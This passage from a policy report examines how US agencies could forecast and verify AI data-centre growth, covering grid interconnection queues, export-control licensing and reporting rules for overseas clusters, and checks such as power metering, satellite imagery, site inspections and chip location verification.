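A new campus takes much longer. In November PJM proposed to study requests from large users and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That review alone would last twice as long as BIS's six-month horizon. If the utility then needs two years for lines and transformers while the owner puts up the building, and installing the chips takes six more months, the project takes three and a half years. BIS would hear of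 it at the end of the third year. The word "developing" in BIS's proposal might move the notice up to the start of construction, but an owner could read the word more narrowly.

By then the important decisions have been made. To find out whether the country would run short of transformers, or whether too many clusters would depend on one gas pipeline, a government would have to ask years earlier. Electricity planners already do this, and the Joint EDCs want PJM's registry to run to the 2042/43 delivery year. Nobody can forecast chips that far ahead, but an annual five-year outlook for land, power and buildings, filed alongside the six-month notice, would be reasonable.

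The outlook should record the stage each project has reached and cite a document that proves it, because "planned" can cover anything from a sketch to a finished hall.

| Stage | Evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Land secured | Deed, lease or purchase option | An option is cheap, and a company may hold several |
| Power requested | Application number and deposit | The same project may have applications elsewhere |
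| Power contracted | Signed agreement with megawatts and dates | The utility may deliver late |
| Under construction | Building permit, transformer orders | The tenant may withdraw |
| Power available | Utility's notice that the connection is live | The hall may stay empty |
| Chips installed | Delivery records and a first passed test | Faults in cooling or the network may delay use |
| Operating | Meter readings and utilisation | |

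Chip orders need a separate line because an owner can send the chips to another site if power is delayed. Each entry should also keep the date and size the owner first gave. Otherwise, a project that slips by six months in every report will always appear to be on schedule.

### Duplicate and speculative requests

Developers have good reasons to request more power than they will use. A company that needs one 240 MW site may apply to three utilities and build wherever it gets connected first. If each utility includes the request in its forecast, the forecasts together count a single project as 720 MW. Rival property companies can also each apply for power in the hope of hosting the same AI developer. Because these requests look unrelated, no utility can tell that at most one of them will lead to a data centre.

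Some applicants have no customer and hope to sell the site with its place in the queue. Utilities have begun to discourage them with special terms for large users, which can include bigger deposits and minimum payments. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that such measures are spreading, but that public opposition to data centres, changing state policies and the way utilities make money complicate them. Utilities generally earn a return on what they build, so they have limited reason to doubt a forecast that calls for more building. Deposits also favour rich companies, which can afford to hold places in several queues at once.

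Such requests can inflate demand forecasts that are already very large. Aton reports that PJM alone expects 70 gigawatts of new demand from large users by 2038, about as much as 590 example clusters would need.

Wrong forecasts of electricity demand cost money. PJM planned a one-off purchase of generating capacity to cover a shortfall of 6,831 MW, according to POWER Magazine, and the size of such a shortfall depends partly on how much demand PJM expects. In an October 2026 filing at FERC, the Department of Energy urged PJM to make sure it can continuously track whether each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" (Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The department wanted the customers who caused the cost of new power plants to pay it. A security agency could use the same record to distinguish real expansion from announcements.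 In September, the House passed a bill to improve demand forecasts, and EPSA, the power producers' trade group, welcomed it in *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand, Protecting Ratepayers* (2026).

Cutting every forecast by half might give roughly the right national total, but it would still put half a data centre in each of two places when a whole one will be built in only one of them. PJM (2025) has been asking its utilities for more granular information, which should help within its own region but won't show that the same company has also applied in Texas. The company knows this, so a cluster report could include a question about which of its planned sites are alternatives to each other. This may be the most useful expansion question, because nobody else can answer it reliably.

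### A worked forecast

Suppose the owner of the example cluster announces three more phases on the same campus. The owner has power and chips for phase A, has land and has applied for power for phase B, and has only an option to buy land for phase C. The probabilities are invented.

| Phase | B200s | Power for the site | Planned opening | Chance of operating by the end of 2029 | Expected B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
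| Existing | 50,000 | 119 MW | Open | 100% | 50,000 |
| A | 20,000 | 48 MW | June 2027 | 90% | 18,000 |
| B | 50,000 | 119 MW | December 2028 | 50% | 25,000 |
| C | 100,000 | 238 MW | December 2029 | 20% | 20,000 |
| Total | 220,000 | 523 MW | | | 113,000 |

The expected number of chips is the sum of each phase's size multiplied by its probability. This gives 113,000 chips, which would need about 268 MW and have a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10²⁰ OP/s. The maximum is 220,000 chips, 523 MW and 5.0 × 10²⁰ OP/s. A press release would probably use the maximum. A six-month notice filed on 15 January 2027 would include only phase A, for a total of 70,000 chips.

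If the owner must build the phases in order, the campus has a 10% chance of staying at 50,000 chips, a 40% chance of ending at 70,000, a 30% chance of ending at 120,000 and a 20% chance of ending at the full 220,000. The expected figure of 113,000 matches none of these outcomes and is well above the most likely one, 70,000. Expected figures work best when officials add up many sites, because some projects will exceed their expected size and others will fall short. Even then the errors may not cancel, because projects would fail all over the country in the same year if lenders lost confidence in AI.

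For a single site, an analyst should look at the whole range of outcomes, which depends on how the phases are linked. If the phases were independent, the chance of completing all three would be 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9%. If each phase is built only after the one before it, the chance is 20%, although the expected number of chips is the same. The difference matters a good deal to a planner deciding whether the local grid could carry the full campus.

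Suppose the owner applies for phase C's power both at home and in another state, but will build at no more than one of the two sites. The chance of building it is still 20% at home, and it is 30% in the other state. The two utilities would then have requests totaling about 475 MW. Because only one site can be built, phase C's expected size across both states is 50,000 chips and its maximum is 100,000, not 200,000.

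Better probabilities would have to come from records of past projects. If officials kept the stages and dates of every project, they could look up how many of those with a power application but no contract were running three years later. If 40 out of 100 were, 40% would be a fair starting point for phase B, and officials could adjust it for the owner's record and the state of the local grid.

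## Getting data on American chips in clusters abroad

The energy surveys and grid registers cover only sites in the countries that run them, and the Defense Production Act gives the US government little power over a foreign company with no American presence. If a Malaysian company wants to install 50,000 B200s near Kuala Lumpur, BIS can't order it to fill in a form. But the company needs the chips and will probably want more in a year or two. BIS can withhold permission for the shipment until someone explains where the chips are going and who will use them.

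### Why reporting duties can follow the chips

US export controls cover the B200 even though factories in Taiwan make many of Nvidia's chips, which may never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, software or equipment. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* describes the two tests for AI chips, one for the type of product and one for its destination. BIS can therefore require a licence for a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia, or for a later sale from one Malaysian company to another.

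A licence application already identifies the buyer and end user and lists the type, number, value and intended use of the goods. BIS can ask for more information before it decides, and can attach conditions to its approval. If it exempts a shipment from licensing, it can make a report a condition of the exemption.

The legal basis is also firmer than for a domestic survey. The Defense Production Act's survey power may lapse within days, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has no expiry date. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce relied on the 2018 Act to bring its November 2026 rule into force without taking comments first. Civil penalties under the 2018 Act can reach twice the value of the transaction, or about $20 million for 334 B200s at an assumed $30,000 each. The maximum fine for ignoring a Defense Production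 Act survey is $10,000.

### Approved data centres and the AI Diffusion Rule

In October 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened its validated end-user programme to data centres. Until then, an exporter generally needed a separate licence for each sale to a country under chip controls. Under the programme, once a data centre operator passed one demanding review, exporters could send it AI chips and most other controlled equipment without individual licences. The applicant had to describe its ownership, sites and customers, explain its physical and cyber security, and accept visits from US officials. This information is close to the upper half of a cluster report, but BIS would receive it only from operators that thought faster shipments were worth the scrutiny.

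The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made it much harder to avoid providing such information. BIS imposed a worldwide licence requirement on advanced chips, with exceptions for close allies and small orders, and capped the computing power most other countries could import. It also split the data centre authorisation into a universal version, for companies from the United States and close allies, and a national version for a single country. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), compliance was due to start on 15 May 2025 and approved operators' baseline security duties in January 2026.

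The limits would have forced companies and officials to track AI computing power by country. A company with universal authorisation could have put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside the closest allies. To place the example cluster in Malaysia, it would have needed the equivalent of about 714,000 B200s worldwide, and proving this would have required an inventory of all its sites, including those in the United States. For buyers without an authorisation, BIS set a total of 790 million TPP (the speed measure that adjusts for number format) per country through 2027. The example cluster has 1.8 billion TPP, more than twice Malaysia's allowance. BIS would have had to keep a running total for each country to know when it reached its limit.

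BIS never collected those figures. After industry and allied governments protested, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the agency left companies unsure for the next year and a half which parts still applied, because some parts restated older guidance. BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026.

### The certifications for H200 sales to China

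In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security eased one of its strictest controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The B200 is too fast to qualify for case-by-case review.

In return, applicants must certify that they meet conditions listed in the Federal Register. Sales to China must not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity away from them. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau must not exceed half of what American customers have received for use in the United States. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment before it leaves,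 to confirm that the chips are no faster than the applicant claims.

The 50% limit is the most interesting of these conditions for an inventory. If American customers had received 100,000 H200s, up to 50,000 could go to China and Macau, and BIS could check this only if it knew both numbers. The limit therefore gives BIS a reason to ask for domestic sales figures, which no domestic rule now requires. But the figures would cover one product at a time and wouldn't show which clusters received the chips. American companies building the largest new sites also mostly want faster chips than the H200. A certification only states that a condition is met, so BIS would still have to request the underlying sales records.

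### Licences for renting to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy B200s could rent them in another country. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 BIS advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a cloud was not subject to export controls. BIS repeated that position in 2014. An operator in Malaysia therefore needed no licence to rent out the chips and had no reason to tell BIS who its customers were.

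Under the rule in force since 19 November, BIS requires a supplier to get a licence for chips it knows will go to an overseas data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or "Country Group D:5", a list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. Knowledge in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by avoiding the question. Renting out a computer is still not an export in itself.

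The licence requirement also applies after delivery. If an operator that had no such customers later takes some on and passes the threshold, whoever makes the transfer, whether the operator, the owner or someone else, must apply for a licence. Morrison Foerster add that this includes companies that took no part in the original sale, and that putting the chips in a foreign-made server does not exempt them from the controls.

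Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. That gives an operator planning another hall of Nvidia chips a strong reason to come forward, but the reason is much weaker for an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

BIS says it will review applications case by case. If it refused nearly all of them, operators would soon stop applying, and BIS would learn little about the operators that kept their Chinese customers anyway. To get useful data, BIS has to approve at least some applications from operators that answer honestly.

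### What an operator has to know about its customers

An operator passes 12 million TPP when it rents these companies its 334th B200, or its 758th H200. Counting chips is easy, but the operator also has to know who its customers are. In a made-up example, a Malaysian cloud company rents B200s to five customers.

| Customer | B200s rented | What a full check finds | B200s that count |
|---|---|---|---|
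| AI developer in Shenzhen | 120 | Headquarters in China | 120 |
| Start-up in Singapore | 150 | Ultimate parent in Shanghai | 150 |
| Online shop in Hong Kong | 200 | Uses them only to recommend products | 0 |
| Reseller in Malaysia | 100 | Rents 80 of them to a company in Beijing | 80 |
| Carmaker in Germany | 300 | No parent in a listed country | 0 |

The total is 350 chips, or 12.6 million TPP, so the company needs a licence. If it had looked only at its customers' addresses, it would have counted just the first and third, since US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. Those two add up to 320 chips, or 11.5 million TPP, which is just below the threshold, so the company would have wrongly concluded that it didn't need a licence.

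Each correction requires a different record. To find the start-up's parent, the company needs ownership documents, which may have to cover several layers of holding companies. Because the rule covers "direct or indirect" access, the company also needs a contract that requires the reseller to name its own customers. The online shop is exempt because BIS left out commercial recommender systems, but the company has to know what the shop runs, and the shop could use the same chips to train a language model at other times.

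The result also depends on whether the customers' chips are counted together. BIS's explanation refers to "an entity" in some places and "companies" in others. If the threshold applied to each customer separately, nobody in the table would come near it. The word "aggregate" in the threshold suggests that the chips are counted together, and a cautious operator would assume so. Morrison Foerster list the threshold and the method of aggregation among the main points companies should consider commenting on.

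TPP is also a rate, which makes part-time rentals harder to assess. A customer that rents 1,000 B200s for eight hours a day gets about the same number of chip-hours as one that rents 333 around the clock. On the natural reading, the first customer has access to 36 million TPP while it is connected, so the operator needs a licence. Monthly billing totals would not show this, so operators should record the largest number of chips each customer uses at once.

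Sites also count together if they are "linked data centers" that share work as a single system. Two linked halls with 200 B200s each for Chinese customers provide 14.4 million TPP together, but 7.2 million each if they operate separately. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest. This would simplify the records and also make it easier to stay just below the threshold.

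### Monthly reports from five countries

The other main part of the November rule requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, which means chips ending up with someone who isn't allowed to have them. The exemption for American companies depends on reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

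Monthly reports would reveal a site's growth sooner than the quarterly notices BIS proposed in 2024. Suppose an American company builds the example cluster in Malaysia, with 20,000 chips arriving in January 2027 and 30,000 in February. BIS should know about the first batch before all of the second has arrived. If the company later moves 5,000 of the chips to its own site in Thailand, it becomes the re-exporter and has to report the move.

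To be useful for a cluster inventory, each report would need the chip model and quantity, the recipient and its parent, the delivery date and the address of the building where the chips will run. A supplier has all of these except perhaps the address, because chips often go to a server maker or a warehouse first. The supplier usually won't know when the chips start work, what network connects them, how much power the site has or who rents the chips. BIS would have to get those facts from the operator.

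How much BIS learns about a 50,000-chip site therefore depends heavily on its location and owner.

| Site with 50,000 B200s | What export controls give BIS |
|---|---|
| Ohio, American owner | Nothing |
| Malaysia, American owner | Suppliers' reports |
| Malaysia, Malaysian owner | Licence applications |
| Germany, German owner, no Chinese customers | No licence application or monthly report |
| Germany, German owner, over 12 million TPP for Chinese companies | Licence application |

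The first row holds even if a Chinese company rents the whole site, because the data centre rule applies only to overseas sites and chips that stay in Ohio are not exports. The fourth row could include some very large clusters. Even if every company complied, BIS would have good records for Malaysia and almost none for Germany.

### Where the records can fail

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is the best-known current case. Stan reports that US officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips, and Johnson mentions reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made $12 billion in deals and that some of the chips may have ended up in China. These are only suspicions. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS does not give Megaspeed as the reason for its November rule.

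A Chinese company can benefit from chips in Southeast Asia in two ways. Someone could resell the chips and ship them to China, in which case the customer list at the original site could show nothing wrong, and only a count of the chips in the building would reveal that some were missing. The company could also rent the chips where they are, which did not generally require a licence before November 2026. Every chip would then be at its recorded location, and only the customer list would reveal the rental. BIS needs both chip counts and customer lists, and a way to compare them.

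Supplier reports miss resale because they cover only what the supplier delivered. If the owner of 50,000 chips quietly sells 1,000 to a neighbour, the delivery figure is still correct but no longer shows how many chips the owner has. The sale may need a licence, but an owner that wants to hide it will not apply for one. To detect such a sale, officials would have to inspect the site or use some technical means of locating the chips.

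A Chinese developer can get around the ownership test by having a shell company in Singapore rent the chips, with a local resident as the registered owner and a private contract that gives the developer control. An operator has a commercial reason to accept the documents it receives, and a small cloud company may have nobody able to question them. An operator also sees only its own applications, while BIS could compare names across many operators' applications and might notice the same director behind ten customers.

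A developer can also stay below the threshold by renting 300 B200s from each of ten unrelated providers. These 3,000 chips would work poorly for training one large model, because no fast network would connect them, but quite well for running many copies of a trained model. BIS could discover this only by collecting customer names from operators below the threshold, which the licence requirement does not do. It could fill much of this gap by requiring any operator with more than, say, 100 B200s to submit a short annual list of customers whose parent companies are in D:5 countries, though many small companies would then have to report.

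Chips from outside American supply chains are even harder to track. A data centre that buys Chinese-made chips from Huawei has no American supplier to file a report and does not depend on Nvidia for future chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could breach US rules, on the grounds that their makers had probably used American technology. The warning may deter banks and multinational customers, but BIS still has no count of the chips. Strict controls may also persuade more buyers to switch to Chinese suppliers, and BIS would then be unable to track their clusters.

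### Industry's objections and the government's answer

Companies that rented to Chinese customers before November can argue that they relied on BIS's opinions from 2009 and 2014. Morrison Foerster describes the agency's claims about the legal status of those earlier rentals as significant but contestable. An operator could also argue that letting a new customer log in to a machine that has not moved or changed hands is not a transfer.

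The government mainly answers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already required a licence to send advanced chips to these companies, wherever they were. Renting gives them much the same computing power, so BIS presents the new control as a "logical extension" of the old one. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, agrees. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said that China had exploited such loopholes for years.

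The extension argument is convincing for new services, because a limit on purchases does little if the same company can rent instead. It is weaker for existing services, because an operator that signed a three-year contract in 2025 had good reason to think it lawful, and 90 days is a short time to trace every customer's parent, apply for a licence and get an answer. The government can reply that it is asking these operators to apply rather than stop at once, and that it exempted recommender systems because they pose less of a threat.

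The choice of countries is harder to defend in public. Bureaucracy Times objects that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for the five and did not show that new licences would work better than enforcing the old controls. BIS may have intelligence that it cannot publish, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries if smugglers move elsewhere. But a Brazilian company cannot find out what Brazil would have to do to get off the list.

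The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is also administering a rule that, according to its announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. By then BIS could publish guidance that settles several practical questions, starting with whether different customers' chips count together and how to treat part-time rentals. Operators need those answers before the February deadline, because without them two companies with identical customers could in good faith reach opposite conclusions about whether to apply.

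## Checking whether a report is accurate

Nearly every figure in a cluster report comes from a company with an interest in what is reported. Officials can catch many errors without leaving their desks. To catch the rest, they have to send someone to the site or rely on data from the chips themselves.

### Comparing the report with itself

The simplest check is whether the parts add up to the total. In the sample report for the example cluster, the 49,200 running, 560 stored and 240 failed chips make 50,000, which matches the total count.

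A reviewer can check the number of chips in each report against the previous one. Suppose the owner reports having 50,000 chips in November, then reports that 3,000 more were delivered and 400 were sold or scrapped. The February report should show 52,600. If it shows 52,000, the owner has to find the missing 600 chips or correct an entry.

The same method works on claims about use. If the cluster ran at the reported 22% of peak and was productive 85% of the time, it performed about 5.5 × 10²⁵ useful operations in November. AI developer B used 70% of the chip-hours, so it performed about 3.8 × 10²⁵ of those operations. If B told another agency that it had started and finished a run of 10²⁶ operations on the cluster that month, one of the two reports would be wrong.

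These checks mostly catch mistakes, because an owner who invents a chip count can just as easily invent a matching server count. Officials need a record written by someone other than the owner to detect a lie.

### Makers' sales records

Nvidia knows how many B200s it has sold, and server makers know which customers received them. BIS can question both under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. It could then look for large buyers that had filed no report, which it could not identify from the filed reports alone. It could also compare the number of chips delivered with the number reported. If suppliers delivered two million B200s to American customers and owners reported 1.7 million, some of the other 300,000 would be in small clusters, in warehouses or on trucks, but BIS would know roughly how many chips it still had to account for.

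Sales records don't show where chips go after the first buyer resells them. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. An intermediary can also falsify its records. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Sales records also omit custom chips such as Google's, but the factory that made them has a record.

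Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities secretly put location trackers in some suspicious shipments of AI chips. The trackers can show where a shipment went, but they give no information about the chips once someone has unpacked them and thrown away the box.

### The electricity meter

Chips need electricity, and the utility measures it with its own meter. An official who knows only the number of servers can estimate how much power the example campus should draw.

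| Step | Power |
|---|---|
| 6,250 servers at a maximum of 14.3 kilowatts each | 89 MW |
| Add 10% for the network and storage | 98 MW |
| Multiply by an assumed PUE of 1.2 for cooling and losses | 118 MW |

The owner used slightly different allowances and put the full load at 119 MW. Both figures are upper limits that assume every server is working at its maximum. The owner also reported a highest reading of 112 MW and an average of 90 MW, which are believable for a busy site.

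Suppose the meter showed 60 MW instead. That would power only about 25,000 chips at full load, so the owner might have counted an order that had not arrived or moved half the chips elsewhere. All 50,000 chips could also be on site but lightly used, perhaps because most users were asleep. If an idle server draws a quarter of its maximum power, 50,000 idle B200s with the network still on would need about 38 MW, so 60 MW would be normal for such a site. The owner might also have capped each chip's power to save money, or the campus might have gas turbines whose output never passes through the utility's meter.

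Hourly power readings can settle many of these questions. A single hour at 110 MW would be good evidence that the equipment exists. A campus that never drew more than 60 MW in three months, and did not generate its own power, probably would not have 50,000 chips in regular use.

A reading of 200 MW would instead suggest about 85,000 chips, 35,000 more than the owner reported. Inefficient cooling is an unlikely explanation, because the PUE would have to be about 2, which is very high for a new AI site. More likely, the meter also serves another tenant's building, or the owner is testing a new hall. The planned 20,000-chip expansion would add 48 MW, more than half of the gap. The reading would also contradict the owner's power entries, because the utility had agreed to deliver no more than 170 MW.

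The power check is too coarse to catch small changes. If the owner secretly sold 1,000 chips, the full load would fall by 2.4 MW, or 2%, and a cool week could have a similar effect. Inspectors also can't tell from the meter which chips are installed. Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kW, so about 70,000 H100s would draw as much power as 50,000 B200s but have only 62% of the B200s' 16-bit speed.

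It is harder still to tell from power use what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 monitoring and enforcement methods by technical readiness and lists power monitoring as ready for rough detection. But a climate simulation can look much like AI training on a power meter, and Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for power monitoring. Researchers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy by combining power, network and chip measurements, but nobody has systematically tested that method on users who disguise their work.

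BIS would also need to get the readings, either by asking the owner for its bills or by asking the utility for hourly data.

### Satellite and thermal images

Anyone can check a large site from above without the owner's help. Epoch AI estimates the size of the biggest data centres from satellite images, permits and companies' public statements. AI data centres need so much cooling that much of the cooling equipment sits outdoors, on the roof or beside the building. Analysts identify the type of equipment, count the units and fans, and estimate how much heat they can remove. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so analysts can then estimate the site's power and, from that, how many chips it has.

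Epoch says the true cooling capacity can be double or half what its analysts estimate from the equipment alone. Permits and company statements often narrow the range. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) lists the largest operating site, Colossus 2, at 946 MW of IT power. At the example cluster's 1.9 kilowatts per chip, that would run about 500,000 B200s. The estimate is good enough to show that Colossus 2 is roughly ten times the size of the example cluster, but the last two digits of the 946 MW figure are not reliable.

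For the example cluster, an error of a factor of two in either direction would put the IT power anywhere from about 50 to 200 MW, which is too wide a range to check a count of 50,000 chips. The estimate is still good enough to notice a campus that nobody has reported, and a series of images is a good check on expansion plans. If the owner says that a second hall is nearly finished and the latest image shows a field, the official can see that the claim is wrong without modeling the cooling fans.

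Infrared images can show roughly whether a site is active, because a hall full of working servers gives off heat and an empty one does not, even if both have rows of chillers outside. Ansari lists infrared among the ways to find undeclared data centres. It would work best on a large, isolated site. Someone hiding chips could put them next to a steelworks or spread them over many small buildings. The hidden sites in Rahman's study of distributed training have 16 H100s each and would draw about 20 kilowatts before cooling, roughly as much as eight kettles. For reasons like this, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres.

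### Inspecting the site

An inspector can establish facts that no meter or photograph will show, such as whether the chips are B200s and how the network connects them. Counting all 6,250 servers would be slow, but a random sample does nearly as well. If a fraction *f* of the servers on the owner's list is missing and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one gap is about

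1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose the owner has secretly sold 1,000 chips, or 125 servers, which is 2% of the total. An inspector who checks 150 servers has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. At five minutes each, this takes about 12 hours. If only 12 servers were missing, the same sample would have a 25% chance of exposing the loss.

The sample works only if the official chooses the servers and the owner has little time to prepare. The inspector should start from a list of serial numbers and rack positions that the owner submitted earlier, so that no server is counted twice. A nameplate is weak evidence, so each sampled machine should also report its chips' identities and run a short speed test. For the network, the inspector can trace a few cables and measure how fast chips in distant racks exchange data.

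Both Ansari and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* conclude that governments could inspect data centres now, without new technology. *Mechanisms* suggests adding security cameras so that no one can remove declared chips between visits. Ansari's main reservation is that inspections take a lot of labour and still leave long gaps.

Staffing inspections in the United States would be manageable. If about 40 American sites had to report and two inspectors spent two days at each one every year, the visits would take 160 working days, less than one full-time job, not counting travel and preparation. Covering thousands of buildings abroad would be harder. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Congress has not given BIS enough money to enforce existing export controls, and that the agency relies on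 outdated computer systems.

### Chips that prove where they are

A timed exchange of messages can provide evidence of a chip's location. A landmark server, which is a computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the round-trip time puts an upper limit on its distance from the server.

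No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer from a chip in two milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres, because the signal had to travel there and back. A chip in mainland China, about 2,000 kilometres away at the nearest point, would take at least 13 milliseconds to answer. Real networks are slower than light, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but not closer.

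The method therefore works well for showing that a chip is not in China, but poorly for identifying the building it is in. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An owner could sell 1,000 chips to a neighbour across the street without changing the result. A slow response may mean only that the network was busy. Chips in storage, such as the 560 in the example cluster, cannot respond at all, so a missing response can also have an innocent explanation.

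A thief who copied a chip's secret key could also answer from a computer in Kuala Lumpur while the chip worked in Shenzhen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats this as the main security problem and predicts chips will need better protection against tampering.

Researchers disagree somewhat about the cost of verifying where chips are. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, found that a software-only version would be feasible and relatively cheap. Ansari, drawing on the same work, gives a figure of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen landmark servers. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Ansari's figure covers setting up and maintaining the system. Following up suspicious results would cost extra, and with millions of chips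 that could easily cost more than the system itself.

CSET thinks location checks would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, but that advocates of the checks have paid too little attention to their shortcomings. It recommends combining the checks with physical inspections and having a third party certified by BIS run the servers. A chip maker would have a conflict of interest in running them, because any missing chip it found could be one it had sold to the wrong customer.

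### The products and the proposed law

Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, to use the tool. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips so far, about twice the number in the example cluster. It uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that it is free.

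Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement to start. It applies only to customers that agree to it, so a smuggler who never deals with Nvidia has no reason to install the software. The requirement may do more to clear honest companies and draw attention to customers that refuse than to find stolen chips. Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that its products are still there.

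No American law required location checks on AI chips as of 5 December 2026. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to wtfvote.us's *Chip Security Act*, although Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote. In July, *Tech* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, carried a report that senators would put the Act into the annual defence bill. In mid-November it was still only under consideration for the bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that on 30 November the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was still calling for the bill to include limits on technology reaching China.

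Earlier versions of the bill differed in how much they required of the chip itself. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), written in July, let exporters choose from a list that included periodic site audits, certifications by American companies that kept secure control of their chips, and timed location checks. A text filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) in late August gave the Commerce Secretary a year to require that chips be fitted before export with a mechanism that "permits location verification." CSET's advice is closer to the July draft, since it would let companies try different methods first and have BIS decide later whether to make one compulsory.

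The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, publicly called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in a March letter. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet them, Newsroom America reports. The representatives put nothing in writing, so this is only Foster's account. Still, Nvidia made a location tool compulsory for some customers eight months after the letter, which makes "infeasible" hard to defend, at least for the software version.

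Every version of the bill concerns exports. A chip that stays in Ohio would not need to prove anything.

### Chips that count their own work

On-chip metering would go further by having each chip keep a trustworthy record of the operations it performs. Officials could then check a developer's claim about a training run without relying on the developer's software. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, and similar counters revealed the error in the Nvidia job whose software had reported twice its true utilisation. These counters are useful when the chips' owner is honest, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

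Ansari describes two stronger designs. One scatters thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which allows a fixed amount of computing before it needs a new authorisation. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The other puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed case with the AI chip, where it monitors all the instructions and data going in and out. This design is easier to protect, but nobody has published a measurement of how much it would slow the chip.

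Neither exists as a product. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres. If chip makers started in January 2027, the meters would come into wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a more optimistic estimate for one version of the sealed processor, which engineers might design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips.

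The table combines Ansari's ratings, from April 2026, with what governments and companies were doing in December.

| Check | Ansari's rating | Present use |
|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | Ready for rough detection | Utilities meter sites, but not to check cluster reports |
| Physical inspection | Ready | Nvidia visits some customers after delivery |
| Chip registry | Near-term | No general US registry |
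| Location check in software | Near-term | Fleet Intelligence, on over 100,000 chips |
| Tamper-resistant location check | Needs research and development | None |
| On-chip metering | Needs research and development | Debugging counters only |

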